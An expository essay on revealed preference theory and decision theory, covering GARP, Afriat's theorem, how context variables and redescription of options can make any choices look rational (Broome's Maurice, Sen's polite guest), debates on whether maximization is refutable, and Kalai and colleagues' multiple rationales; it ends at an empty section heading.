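# When adding context variables makes any behavior look rational

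## How choices are tested for consistency, and what a context variable does to the test

In revealed preference theory, economists infer what people prefer from what they choose. Paul Samuelson set out the theory's first axiom in 1938. To test whether someone's choices are consistent, economists look for a preference order, or a utility function, under which every recorded choice was a best available option. Such an order or function rationalizes the choices. If none exists, the choices are inconsistent, and economists usually conclude that the person made mistakes or was not maximizing anything.

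Another explanation for an inconsistent record is that the person's preferences depend on a context variable, which is something besides the option itself, such as the date, the other options on the menu, the wording of the offer, or what the person owned beforehand. If preferences may vary with context, two choices that seemed inconsistent can each express a different preference. Economists, philosophers and machine-learning researchers have all explained behavior this way, often rightly, because people do want different things at different times. But because of how consistency tests work, the same explanation can fit any record unless something restricts how context variables may be used.

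### Choices from menus

Suppose someone picks tea from a menu of tea, coffee and juice, and later picks coffee from a menu of tea and coffee. The only change was the removal of juice, which the person had not chosen. This pattern violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which requires that an option chosen from a set also be chosen from every smaller set that contains it. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) recall in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* that IIA is necessary and sufficient for a single ranking of the options to explain a person's choices from all the subsets of a given set. It is necessary because the best item on a long list is also the best item on any shorter list that includes it.

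The rule's other names include Sen's condition α and Chernoff's axiom. It differs from the condition of the same name in Kenneth Arrow's theory of voting, as *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (2020) notes. Arrow's condition concerns how a group's ranking of two candidates depends on the voters' rankings of those two.

IIA is sufficient only when the record includes enough menus. *Irrational Random Utility Models* (2024) gives the same equivalence for records that include every menu of two and every menu of three options. Without the three-option menus, choices can satisfy IIA even when no order fits them. For example, no order fits the choices of someone who picks tea over coffee, coffee over juice, and juice over tea, but these choices satisfy IIA because none of the menus contains another. If the record also includes the menu of all three drinks, the choices violate IIA, because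 whichever drink the person picks there was rejected in one of the two-drink menus.

When records of choices are incomplete, economists look for cycles directly. Picking one option while another was available reveals a preference for the first over the second. If a chain of such preferences returns to its starting point, with at least one strict preference along the way, no single preference order can explain the choices. In *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) trace this condition for menus to Marcel Richter's 1966 work and survey many related conditions, the best known of which concerns shopping.

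### Choices from budgets

A shopper's "menu" is every bundle of goods that their money would buy at the current prices. Let xₜ be the bundle bought on occasion t (a list of quantities, one for each good) and pₜ the prices on that occasion, so the amount spent is pₜ · xₜ. If another bundle y would have cost no more than xₜ at those prices, the purchase reveals a preference for xₜ over y. If y would have cost less, the preference is strict, because the shopper could have bought y and spent the change on a little more of everything.

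The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, forbids cycles of revealed preference that contain a strict step. *Empirical Revealed Preference* (Crawford and De Rock, 2013) describes a test for it that Hal Varian proposed in 1982. The economist lists every direct revealed preference in the data, then extends the list by transitivity (if x is preferred to y and y to z, then x is preferred to z). The data violate GARP if the extended list shows x preferred to y for any pair where x was strictly cheaper than y when the shopper bought y. With two goods, comparing purchases two at a time is enough, but with more goods a cycle can run through three or more purchases even if no two of them conflict directly.

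The example from here on is a shopper who buys soup and salad. On Monday a soup costs 2 and a salad costs 1, and the shopper buys 4 soups and 1 salad. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and the shopper buys 1 soup and 4 salads.

| | Prices (soup, salad) | Bought | Cost | Cost of the other day's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | (2, 1) | (4, 1) | 9 | 6 |
| Tuesday | (1, 2) | (1, 4) | 9 | 6 |

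On each day the shopper spent 9 when the other day's bundle would have cost 6. Monday's purchase therefore reveals a strict preference for (4, 1) over (1, 4), and Tuesday's reveals the reverse. These preferences form a cycle of length two, which violates GARP. The behavior also looks slightly odd, since the shopper bought mostly soup on the day soup was expensive and mostly salad on the day salad was expensive.

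### Afriat's theorem

The economist Sydney Afriat proved that if a shopper's purchases pass GARP, they can always be explained as the shopper maximizing something. He circulated the result in a 1964 discussion paper, *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data*, which appeared in a journal in 1967.

A utility function that gives every bundle the same number makes every affordable bundle a best one, so it rationalizes any purchases. For this reason, Chambers and Echenique (2022) say in *Empirical Welfare Economics* that some structure on utility is unavoidable. The usual assumption is that utility is increasing, meaning that more is better. A weaker assumption is also enough, that near any bundle there is always another that the shopper likes more.

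Given that assumption, Afriat's theorem makes the following statements equivalent for any finite list of purchases:

- The purchases satisfy GARP.
- Some increasing utility function rationalizes them.
- There are numbers uₜ and strictly positive numbers λₜ, one of each for every purchase, such that for every pair of purchases s and t

  uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ · (xₛ − xₜ).

Here uₜ is the utility of the bundle bought on occasion t, and λₜ is the utility of an extra unit of money on that occasion. The product pₜ · (xₛ − xₜ) is how much more the other bundle would have cost at the prices on occasion t. Under the inequality, the utility of an unchosen bundle can exceed that of the chosen one by at most the utility of the extra money needed to buy it. If the other bundle was cheaper, the extra cost is negative, so its utility must be lower.

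In the example, the extra cost is 6 − 9 = −3 in both directions, so the two inequalities are u₂ ≤ u₁ − 3λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 3λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −3(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when λ₁ and λ₂ are both positive.

If the numbers exist, they define a utility function. The utility of any bundle x is the smallest of the values uₜ + λₜ pₜ · (x − xₜ) over all the purchases t. A bundle that the shopper could have afforded on occasion t gets at most uₜ, because it cost no more than xₜ that day. The bundle xₜ itself gets exactly uₜ, because the inequalities ensure that no other term is smaller. So no bundle the shopper could have afforded had higher utility than the one purchased. The function is also continuous and concave (roughly, each further unit adds no more than the one before), so assuming these two properties doesn't make the test harder to pass on data of this kind. Since the inequalities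 are linear in the unknown numbers, a computer can search for a solution by linear programming.

GARP already allows the amount a consumer spends to vary with the occasion for any reason, but it does not allow the ranking of bundles to vary. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (Polisson and Quah, 2024) gives the example of a consumer who buys one unit of each of two goods when both cost 1 and two units of each when both cost 2. These choices satisfy GARP, even though buying more at double the price looks wasteful. The second purchase could be food for a holiday.

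### Measuring the size of a violation

A pass-or-fail test gives the same result for a shopper who wastes pennies and one who wastes a third of the budget. Afriat therefore proposed an efficiency index in 1973, ranging from 0 to 1, that measures how far budgets must be shrunk before the violations of GARP disappear. Every amount spent is multiplied by a fraction e, and a bundle counts as rejected only if it would have cost no more than the reduced amount. The index is the upper limit of the values of e at which GARP holds.

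In the example, the reduced sum is 9e and the other bundle costs 6. As long as 9e is greater than 6, each purchase reveals a strict preference for the bundle bought over the other. At e = 2/3, the reduced sum equals 6, the preferences become weak, and the cycle no longer counts as a violation, so the efficiency index is 2/3.

Polisson and Quah interpret the index as money wasted. If an increasing utility function ranks (1, 4) at least as high as (4, 1), the soup-and-salad shopper could have done as well on Monday for 6. If it ranks (4, 1) higher, the shopper could have done better on Tuesday for 6. So under any increasing utility function, the shopper wasted a third of the money on at least one of the two days. With an index of 0.95, some increasing utility function would put the waste at no more than about 5 percent of each purchase.

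### What a context label does

The waste disappears if the shopper's tastes differ between Monday and Tuesday. Suppose each purchase has a label, and utility depends on both the bundle and the label, requiring only that more is better under each label. The shopper chooses the bundle but takes the label as given, so on Monday the shopper compares all affordable bundles using Monday's utility. The observations that share a label form a context cell. Some utility function of this kind rationalizes the record exactly when the purchases within each context cell satisfy GARP.

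A utility function with labels rationalizes the whole record exactly when the purchases under each label satisfy GARP. Suppose such a function exists. With the label fixed at Monday, it is an ordinary increasing utility function that rationalizes all the Monday purchases, so by Afriat's theorem those purchases satisfy GARP. The same holds for every other label. Conversely, suppose the purchases under each label satisfy GARP. Afriat's theorem then gives a utility function for each label, and together these form a utility function with labels that rationalizes the whole record. They can always be combined this way because no requirement connects the utility for one label with the utility for another.

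*Measuring Hidden Consumer Heterogeneity with Revealed Preferences* (Seror, 2025) contains a closely related result, in which the cells contain people instead of days. Seror sorts consumers into groups whose pooled purchases satisfy GARP, so by Afriat's theorem each group has its own utility function. Seror also notes that a single observation satisfies GARP trivially. A violation would need a bundle that cost strictly less than itself.

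One label per observation therefore rationalizes any behavior. In the example, "Monday" and "Tuesday" suffice. Let Monday's utility be the number of soups raised to the eighth power, times the number of salads, and let Tuesday's be the same with soup and salad exchanged. With a budget of 9, the single best bundle is 4 soups and 1 salad at Monday's prices, and 1 soup and 4 salads at Tuesday's. The efficiency index within each cell is 1. But a shopper with Monday's utility spends eight-ninths of any budget on soup, and that fraction is derived only from the one purchase it is meant to explain. If the shopper had bought 2 soups and 5 salads on Monday, a different exponent would have explained that purchase equally well.

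The same thing happens with menus. IIA compares choices from different menus, so if the menu itself is the context variable, every menu is a separate cell and no comparison is left. The tea drinker can then prefer tea when juice is on offer and coffee when it is not, without violating IIA. There can be good reasons for building a theory this way. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) includes a construction in which the full set of available lotteries enters the utility function. The resulting preferences are complete and transitive, but the ranking of two lotteries may depend on which others were available. Preferences can therefore be complete and transitive within each context, however often they reverse between contexts.

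### Three questions to ask of a context variable

A context variable can be observed independently or inferred from the choices it explains. A calendar shows which day was Monday whatever the shopper bought. But an economist who infers a "soup mood" from four soups in the basket can always assign moods so that the choices within each mood pass the consistency test. Liang's (2016) *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data* studies an analyst who sees what a person chose and from which set, but not the frame that determined the person's preference. The analyst can give every observation its own preference, or fit one preference to all of them and call the misfits errors. Liang points out that this decision matters because errors and differing preferences have different implications for the person's welfare and for predicting what the person will do next.

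Missing data can undermine the test in the same way as an invented mood. Crawford and De Rock cite Varian's 1988 result that if all the quantities or all the prices of one good are missing, they can always be filled in so that the data pass. Suppose the soup-and-salad shopper also bought bread at a price of 1 on both days, none on Monday and four loaves on Tuesday, and nobody recorded it. Tuesday's full basket would then have cost 10 on Monday, more than the 9 the shopper spent, so the choices would no longer form a cycle. A receipt would show that the shopper did buy the bread, but without one the bread is only an assumption, and assumptions of this kind could make any purchases pass. Crawford and De Rock expect similar trouble with reference points, the levels from which people measure gains and losses, because researchers generally cannot observe them and a change in them can alter preferences.

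The more cells a context variable divides the data into, the fewer pairs of purchases can contradict each other. Twenty purchases in a single cell form 190 pairs. Two cells of ten leave 90 pairs, ten cells of two leave 10, and twenty cells leave none. Even the remaining pairs may be poor evidence, because two purchases can conflict only if each bundle was affordable when the shopper bought the other. A test's power, usually defined as the probability that it detects someone choosing at random, takes this into account. Seror's grocery data, from 480 American households over 26 months, show how easily a small cell can pass the test. The pooled purchases of two households were consistent with one utility function about 99 percent of the time. When the two also had to be consistent with everyone else in their group, the figure fell to 37 percent.

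The context-cell result depends on having no assumption that links preferences in one cell to those in another, and even a modest one can restore the test. Suppose weather records show that Tuesday was colder than Monday, and the theory adds that cold never turns a shopper away from a bundle with more soup towards one with more salad. Monday's purchase revealed a strict preference for (4, 1) over (1, 4). Under the added assumption, the shopper must have had the same preference on Tuesday, yet bought (1, 4) when (4, 1) was cheaper. The weather therefore can't explain the purchases, even though each has its own weather label. If Tuesday had been warmer, the same assumption would have allowed both purchases, and the weather would have been a reasonable explanation. Other assumptions limit how far tastes may drift from one year to the next, or require one feature of preferences to be the same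 in every cell. Liang cites a 2012 study of this last kind by Einav, Finkelstein, Pascu and Cullen, which compared people's decisions in six financial domains. The same attitude to risk across all six could account for the decisions of just over 30 percent of them.

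## Describing an option by what was turned down

Adding a label such as "Monday" keeps the options fixed and lets the preferences vary. Philosophers usually keep a single preference order and write the context into the options instead, so that one option becomes two. They call this redescription "reindividuation", and the context they most often add is the alternative that the person turned down. The two methods are formally close, since a utility function over bundles and labels is also a utility function over labeled bundles.

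### Maurice and the polite guest

The best-known case comes from the philosopher John Broome, who presented it in *Weighing Goods* (1991). A man called Maurice stays home when the alternative is a trip to Rome. He goes to Rome when the alternative is mountaineering, and he goes mountaineering when the alternative is staying home. If A ≻ B stands for a preference for A over B, his preferences are

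home ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home.

This is a cycle, so it violates transitivity. But Maurice can explain himself, as Filipović (2024) recounts in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*. Cities bore him and mountains frighten him, which accounts for the first two preferences. He also hates to be a coward, and he thinks it cowardly to stay home when he could have gone to the mountains. Going to Rome instead of the mountains seems to him cultured, so cowardice doesn't come into that choice. The redescription splits home in two:

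home without cowardice ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home with cowardice.

Now there are four options and no cycle.

The economist Amartya Sen gave a similar example in 1993 about a polite guest. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) gives a version in which a friend offers the guest two desserts and keeps the other. The guest takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but when offered the two apples, politely takes the small one. The cycle disappears once "the big apple, leaving my friend the small one" counts as a separate option.

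Dasgupta, Kumar and Pattanaik (1999), in *Consistent Choice and Falsifiability of the Maximization Hypothesis*, give a variant that violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The guest takes an apple from a tray with several apples, oranges and pears, but takes an orange from a tray with several oranges and a single apple, because taking the last apple would be rude. One ranking explains both choices if it puts an apple from among several above an orange, and an orange above the last apple.

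Sen concluded that nobody can judge whether choices are consistent by looking at the choices alone. Two statements can contradict each other, but choices are not statements, and whether taking an apple conflicts with taking an orange depends on what the guest was trying to do.

Dasgupta and colleagues construct a game to show that good manners aren't even necessary. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first and the column player's second.

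| | Left | Center | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Middle | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 1, 10 | 0, 0 |

Each player drops any move that never does better than some other move and sometimes does worse. The row player drops Bottom first, since Middle always gives at least as high a payoff. The column player then settles on Right, and the row player's best move against Right is Top. If Middle is removed, the column player settles on Center, hoping for the payoff of 10, and the row player does better against Center with Bottom. So the row player picks Top from all three moves but Bottom when only Top and Bottom are available. This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, even though the row player wants the highest payoff in both cases. An observer who saw only the moves would call these choices inconsistent, but could have predicted them from the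 payoff table.

### A recipe that fits any cycle

Maurice's redescription follows a recipe that works without any cowardice. Let A(B) mean "A when the alternative is B". Then any cycle A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A becomes

A(B) ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A(C),

which is transitive.

Describing options by their alternatives can remove every restriction that transitivity places on choices between pairs. Three options make three pairs, and a person can choose from them in eight ways. Six of these patterns match a ranking, and transitivity excludes the other two, which are cycles. If A is split by its alternative, the comparisons form a chain from A(B) to B to C to A(C), so no cycle is possible and all eight patterns fit. With four options there are 64 patterns, of which transitivity excludes 40. If every option is split by its alternative, all 64 fit, because each redescribed option occurs in exactly one choice and a ranking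 can put everything chosen above everything rejected. This is another form of the earlier case, in which each observation has its own label.

Filipović uses an investor called Herb to show what the recipe permits. Herb wants only the highest return on his money, but he hates the thought of buying Fiat shares when the alternative is Volkswagen, or Volkswagen shares when the alternative is Renault. He likes Fiat well enough when the alternative is Renault. So he prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat, even though the alternative doesn't change what a Fiat share will earn. Yet treating "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" as different options removes his cycle, just as distinguishing the two kinds of home removed Maurice's.

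Broome concluded in 1991 that if people may redescribe options without restriction, every pattern of preference is transitive under some description, so the requirement of transitivity rules nothing out. Other requirements face the same problem, and Filipović notes that Broome also raised it for the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which is at issue in the Allais choices between gambles.

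Cowardice, however, can explain fewer patterns of choice than the recipe can. Suppose Maurice can also go white-water rafting, which frightens him as much as mountaineering does, and that staying home is equally cowardly whichever frightening trip he refuses. He picks mountaineering over home, home over rafting, and rafting over mountaineering. Cowardice can't remove this cycle, because staying home is the same cowardly option in both choices. The recipe treats "home when the alternative is mountaineering" and "home when the alternative is rafting" as separate options, so it can rank them as far apart as necessary. In the terms used for the soup-and-salad shopper, cowardice puts both refusals in one context cell, where they can conflict, while the recipe gives each menu its own cell. If the only options are Rome, home and the mountains, no choices Maurice makes can distinguish the two explanations.

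### Broome's justifiers

Broome (1993), in *Can a Humean be moderate?*, argues against a view of rationality that goes back to David Hume. He defines a Humean as someone who believes that no preference can be irrational, not even a preference for the destruction of the world over a scratched finger. An extreme Humean also accepts any combination of preferences, while a moderate Humean considers certain combinations irrational, such as a cycle, or a preference for the means to the result one likes less.

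A moderate Humean needs transitivity to rule out some combinations of preferences, and so must limit how options can be redescribed. But any such limit amounts to telling Maurice that he may not care about the difference between two ways of staying home. That means judging a single preference irrational on its own, which no Humean will do. Mamou quotes Broome's conclusion that a moderate Humean must therefore "either become extreme or cease to be a Humean".

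Broome accepted the limit and gave up Humeanism. Filipović sets out the two versions of the limit that Broome offered. The principle of individuation counts two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other, a difference Broome calls a justifier. Without a justifier, Maurice's two kinds of home are the same outcome and his preferences remain cyclic. The alternative, a rational requirement of indifference, lets Maurice distinguish the two outcomes but requires him to be indifferent between them when no justifier separates them. Maurice would violate this requirement, because his redescribed order runs from home(Rome) down to home(mountaineering), with Rome and the mountains in between, so transitivity makes him strictly prefer the first kind of home to the second.

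For Broome, what counts as a justifier depends on goodness. If staying home really is cowardly when Maurice could have gone to the mountains, then staying home is a worse outcome in that case, and he has a justifier. Herb has none as long as a Fiat share is equally good whatever else was on offer.

Filipović tests this by changing the story. Suppose that if Maurice stayed home, he would watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly for watching mountains on television after refusing to climb one. His three preferences are the same, but he has a new reason for them. To decide whether silliness is a justifier, we have to know whether it makes the outcome worse. But the only way to find out seems to be to ask whether Maurice can rationally prefer to avoid it, and we were supposed to use the justifier to answer that question. If silliness counts, Herb's hatred seems to count too, since both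 are unpleasant feelings caused by a particular alternative, and Broome would need a list of permitted feelings. If silliness doesn't count, Maurice can reasonably ask why he should ignore something that matters to him.

These objections are serious for justifiers as an account of rationality, but less serious if the aim is only to keep a theory testable. A requirement of indifference links context cells, like the earlier assumption that cold weather never turns a shopper from soup to salad. Even if no one can defend the requirement philosophically, it makes transitivity testable again, as long as somebody writes down the list of justifiers before seeing the choices. An observer who adds "silliness" to the list after meeting Maurice is again adding a variable to make the choices look rational.

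### Preferences between things no one could offer

The philosopher James Dreier hoped to defend moderate Humeanism. In *Rational preference* (1996), he finds "very strong attractions" in Humeanism, and his remedy is to let Maurice care about whatever he likes but check whether his other preferences support his explanation.

Maurice's redescribed order contains four options and therefore six pairs. He can actually face only three of them: home against Rome, Rome against the mountains, and the mountains against home. He can't choose between mountaineering and home(Rome), for example, because if mountaineering is on offer, staying home is home(mountaineering). Dreier calls preferences over the other three pairs non-practical, and thinks that people can work them out by imagination. Maurice ranks home(Rome) above Rome and Rome above the mountains, so transitivity requires him to rank home(Rome)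 above the mountains. He can ask himself whether he would rather stay home than climb if staying home weren't cowardly. His preferences are transitive if he would, but irrational if he wouldn't, or if he had never noticed the cycle and doesn't care what he turns down.

Mamou gives two counterexamples to this test. Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice for different reasons. She chooses the mountains over home because she loves skiing, and Rome over the mountains because she loves the city. She chooses home over Rome because Italy and her own country are old rivals, and being in Italy when she could have been at home makes her homesick. Nothing in her story suggests that she prefers home(Rome) to the mountains, so she fails the test that Maurice passed, though her reasons seem no worse than his. Alanis is like Mauricette except that, when asked, she does prefer home(Rome) to the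 mountains, because she values the relief of not being homesick in Rome more than skiing. She passes the test, but her cycle comes from how she feels about Rome, and Mamou thinks this preference is not what justifies it. If Mamou is right, passing the test is neither necessary nor sufficient for being rational.

The Mauricette case depends on asking her Maurice's question. What her reason splits is Rome, not home, and her redescribed order is

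Rome(mountaineering) ≻ mountaineering ≻ home ≻ Rome(home).

She needs a non-practical preference for Rome without homesickness over home, and she probably has it because she loves the city. Mamou sees that Dreier could reply along these lines, by testing every such pair, but objects that people would then have to make a great many imaginary comparisons before they could call themselves rational.

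Herb is the harder case. Filipović points out that Herb can supply every non-practical preference Dreier might ask for. Herb likes Fiat when the alternative is Renault, so he can sincerely rank that Fiat above Volkswagen, and above the Fiat he hates. His choices are still circular, yet he passes the test. Dreier had argued that the test keeps its practical significance because an action is only as rational as the preferences behind it, and the rationality of those preferences depends on what else the person prefers. But imaginary preferences like Herb's can be supplied for any cycle.

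Dreier's remedy doesn't help an observer who has only a record of choices. The three extra pairs are by definition absent from that record, so the remedy rules out none of the eight possible patterns of choice among three options. People can fail the test only through what they say about themselves.

### Letting the chooser decide what matters

Mamou answers that Broome asked decision theory to do something outside its scope. Leonard Savage, who gave expected utility theory its standard axioms in 1954, required a description of the possible states of the world to leave out nothing relevant. Mamou takes this to mean that every description of a decision comes with the claim that it includes everything the chooser cares about. Maurice can make that claim for the list of three options or for the list of four, but not for both. He is irrational if the three-option list is complete, but not if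 the four-option list is. Deciding which list is right requires a separate theory of representation, which nobody has yet written.

Mamou keeps the two theories apart to distinguish bad decisions from bad descriptions. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people. Most subjects prefer saving 200 for certain to a one-third chance of saving all 600, and most also prefer a one-third chance that nobody dies to the certainty that 400 die. Both pairs of programs involve the same numbers of survivors and deaths, but Mamou observes that the answers are inconsistent only if the subjects care about nothing except how many people live and die.

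A possible objection is that some versions of decision theory don't depend on how finely one describes the options. In Richard Jeffrey's version, the desirability of a coarse option is the average of its finer versions, weighted by how likely each is. With C for "looking like a coward",

Des(home) = Des(home and not C) · P(not C | home) + Des(home and C) · P(C | home).

So home has one value, somewhere between its good and its bad form, but Mamou argues that Maurice doesn't choose by that value because he knows what the alternative is each time. Suppose home without cowardice is worth 10 to him, Rome 6, mountaineering 4 and home with cowardice 0. If cowardice is as likely as not, home is worth 5, and he should choose Rome over home and home over mountaineering, the opposite of what he does in both cases. On Mamou's account, the probability of cowardice is instead 0 when the alternative is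 Rome and 1 when it is mountaineering. Home is then worth 10 in the first choice and 0 in the second, which fits what Maurice does and leaves the dispute unresolved.

Herb's case is a problem for this answer too. He cares a great deal whether the alternative to Fiat is Renault or Volkswagen, so the complete description of his problem treats Fiat as two options, one for each alternative. Filipović considers banning descriptions that merely name the alternative, but finds the ban easy to get around. Herb might believe that Italian car shares will do worse than German ones because Italy was subordinate to Germany in the Second World War. This belief is about history, but it matters only when Volkswagen is the alternative, so it makes the same cycle of preferences look rational.

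According to Filipović, the underlying problem is that the chooser's interests determine both what counts as a separate outcome and how the outcomes are ranked. If someone ranks an option in two different places, they had some reason for doing so, and that reason also justifies treating the option as two outcomes. Mamou could add rules about which reasons count, but then those rules, rather than the chooser's interests, would determine which outcomes are separate.

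Philip Pettit argued in 1991 that people choose options for their properties. For example, John wants to go to the cinema but also doesn't want to, because going would disappoint his mother. Pettit concluded that decision theory needs an outside account of when two outcomes are the same, and he would take it from everyday psychology. Mamou agrees that something is missing but finds no argument for using everyday psychology to supply it. Roberto Fumagalli replied in 2020 to the charge that redescription makes decision theory trivial, but Filipović finds his reply hard to distinguish from Broome's and Mamou's.

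### Keeping the options coarse

Filipović argues against redescribing options at all, starting from money pumps. A money pump is a series of trades that leaves a person with cyclic preferences back at the start with less money, and many philosophers take it as proof that cyclic preferences are irrational. Redescription makes Maurice's preferences transitive but doesn't protect him from the pump. Suppose he starts with a mountaineering trip. He pays a euro to exchange it for Rome, and another to give up Rome and stay home. When the trader offers him the mountains again, staying home becomes cowardly, so he pays a third euro to go climbing.

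Broome thought this money pump was merely sharp practice, like stealing Maurice's shirt and selling it back to him. The trader's last offer turns a good evening at home into a cowardly one. Filipović answers that the trader has no information that Maurice lacks and makes only honest offers, so if there is any reason to avoid money pumps, there is reason to avoid this one. Nobody can trade "home without cowardice", because it can't change hands. The money pump therefore supports transitivity only for coarse options such as "home", and Maurice's preferences among those are a counterexample to transitivity. Filipović also doubts that the threat is real, citing a 2016 review by Hal Arkes, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig of more than 100 studies in which people violated the axioms. The review found no evidence that anyone had pumped them for money.

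Filipović proposes that an option is whatever a person can choose, exchange and end up with regardless of the alternatives. A stolen $100 and a gift of $100 are still different options, because how the person got the money doesn't depend on the alternatives. Staying home, however, is the same option whatever Maurice turned down. On this view, his preferences are intransitive but reasonable, so transitivity is not a universal requirement. It holds in some domains, and elsewhere a rule of choice is rational if it performs well in its environment, an idea Filipović takes from Gigerenzer. If Maurice finds all three plans acceptable, he can take the first one offered and stop, and no trader will lead him through a cycle of trades.

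This approach has the advantage of still counting a cycle as a cycle. Herb can no longer hide his by relabeling his shares, and anyone who thinks transitivity governs investment for profit can say that he violates it. But Filipović only sketches which environments call for which rules. Until someone completes that account, people can excuse any cycle by saying "transitivity doesn't apply here," just as they could by saying "that was a different option." The domain now serves as the context variable, so it needs the same restriction that the description needed.

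### Can anyone refute the claim that people maximize?

Economists have had much the same argument about their own central assumption, which Lawrence Boland stated in 1981 as "all decision-makers maximize something". Boland concluded that evidence can neither verify nor refute this, because nobody can check every decision-maker or rule out everything a person might be maximizing. Bruce Caldwell agreed in 1983 but gave a different reason, that the claim is empty until someone specifies what people maximize. Until then, he wrote, they might as well be maximizing "glitch", when nobody knows what glitch is. He added that a violation of revealed preference needn't count against maximization, because the person's tastes or information may have changed in the meantime.

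Hodgson (2012), in *On the Limits of Rational Choice Theory*, argues that experiments have refuted the claim that people maximize explicit payoffs, such as money, but can't refute the claim that they maximize utility. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and both get nothing if the other rejects the proposal. A responder who wanted only money would accept any positive offer, but responders often don't. This doesn't refute utility maximization, because utility may include honor, custom or fairness, and nobody can observe it.

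Hodgson argues that inconsistent choices can't show that someone is irrational either. Someone who prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X made those choices at different moments, so the two Zs were never quite identical, and calling them Z₁ and Z₂ removes the cycle. Hodgson also writes utility as U = f(X, E), where X is what the person consumes and E is everything else about the situation. Even if f never changes, E always changes at least slightly, so any reversal in the choice of X may be due to E. In effect, E labels each observation separately. But the argument fails if a tiny change in E can alter utility only slightly.

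Hodgson says that utility maximization is not a tautology, since people might in fact maximize nothing. He objects that a theory compatible with any behavior explains none of it. When economists such as Gary Becker derive testable predictions from maximization, the predictions come from assumptions they have added.

Dasgupta and colleagues reject the reasoning of both Boland and Caldwell. Against Boland, they offer a claim of the same logical form: for every person not raised in a clinic, some air pollutant the person breathed as an infant makes everyone exposed to it completely bald by the age of 25. The list of pollutants may be endless, but one such person who still has hair at 30 refutes the claim. Against Caldwell, they define maximization without mentioning what anyone maximizes. For a fixed set of options and possible menus, a person is a maximizer if a single ranking rationalizes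 all the person's choices. The ranking may be by anything, even "glitch". Choices that no single ranking rationalizes are a violation, whether the cause was confusion, new information or a change of taste.

Stated this way, the hypothesis is refutable once the options are fixed. Dasgupta and colleagues end up agreeing with Boland that the difficulty lies in fixing them. Their example is a man who eats beef stew on cold days and rice salad on hot ones. An observer who ignores the weather sees two different choices from one menu. If the weather is part of each option's description, there are four options and a ranking fits his choices. Every option has endless features, and the observer can't tell from the choices which of them the man cares about. A violation may mean that he isn't maximizing or that the observer has listed his options wrongly. A record without violations is just as inconclusive,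 because violations might appear if the options were described as he sees them.

The verdict depends on there being unlimited possible descriptions. Dasgupta and colleagues note that if the number were finite, a violation under every description would refute the hypothesis. Suppose the only admissible descriptions of Maurice's options are the plain one and the one with cowardice. If he then chooses mountaineering over home, home over rafting and rafting over mountaineering, his choices form a cycle under both descriptions, so he is not maximizing.

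## Counting how many preference orders a set of choices needs

An economist can allow every feature of a situation to matter, instead of restricting which ones may, and count the different preferences they bring in. Kalai and colleagues do this by letting a person apply different preference orders to different menus. They call a list of orders a "rationalization by multiple rationales" if, for every menu, the person's choice is the best available option under at least one order on the list. A separate order for every menu would fit any choices, so they look for the shortest list that works. The longer that list is, the less meaningful they consider the explanation.

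The definition limits the number of orders but doesn't fix which order applies to which menu. In the terms used for the soup-and-salad shopper, each order has its own context cell, and the analyst may put a menu into whichever cell suits it.

### The diner and the frog's legs

The standard example comes from a 1957 book by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. A diner chooses chicken when the menu has only steak and chicken, but steak when the menu also has frog's legs. Like the tea drinker's choices, this violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Two preference orders explain his choices, one with steak above chicken when frog's legs are on the menu, and one with chicken above steak when they aren't. The switch is also sensible if he can infer something about the quality of the other dishes from seeing frog's legs on the menu.

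The number of orders needn't match the number of motives a person has. Kalai and colleagues describe someone who picks the most moral option available, but switches to the most selfish one if the moral choice would require too much personal sacrifice. These choices can violate IIA, and two orders explain them. Someone else picks the most selfish option only when every available option falls below some moral standard. This person also has two motives, but needs only one order. It ranks the options that meet the standard by morality, and below them ranks the rest by self-interest.

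### Why N − 1 orders are always enough

Suppose there are N options, and a choice function specifies which one the person picks from each possible menu. N orders can explain any choice function, since each option can be at the top of one of them. Kalai and colleagues show that N − 1 orders are enough. Let b be an option that the person does not pick from the full menu. Each of the other N − 1 options gets an order that puts it first and b second. If the person picks something other than b from a menu, the order with that option at the top explains the choice. If the person picks b, the menu can't be the full one, so some option x is missing from it. In the order that starts with x and then b, b is the best option available.

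For the diner, b could be frog's legs. The two orders are then

steak ≻ frog's legs ≻ chicken, and chicken ≻ frog's legs ≻ steak.

They fit his choices, but they rank frog's legs second whatever he thinks of them.

Kalai and colleagues also prove that the share of choice functions that need all N − 1 orders approaches 100 percent as N grows. Suppose N − 2 orders were enough for some choice function. We can assume that each has a different option at the top, because if two orders share a top option, we can move it to the bottom of one of them and the orders will still account for every choice. Then at least two options, a and b, are not at the top of any order. Label them so that at most (N − 2)/2 orders rank a above b, and let T be the set of options at the top of those orders.

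Now take any menu that includes a, b and all of T. The person can't pick a from it. In the smaller group of orders, something in T beats a, and in the other orders b does. There are at least 2^((N−2)/2) such menus, and someone choosing at random would avoid a in all of them with a probability of at most (1 − 1/N) raised to that power. There are fewer than N² · 2^N ways to pick a, b and T, so the share of choice functions that fewer than N − 1 orders can explain is at most

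N² · 2^N · (1 − 1/N)^(2^((N−2)/2)).

With 20 options, this is already below 0.2 percent. So functions that need the maximum number of orders are very common, but Kalai and colleagues found it hard to write one down for an arbitrary N.

### The counts for three and four options

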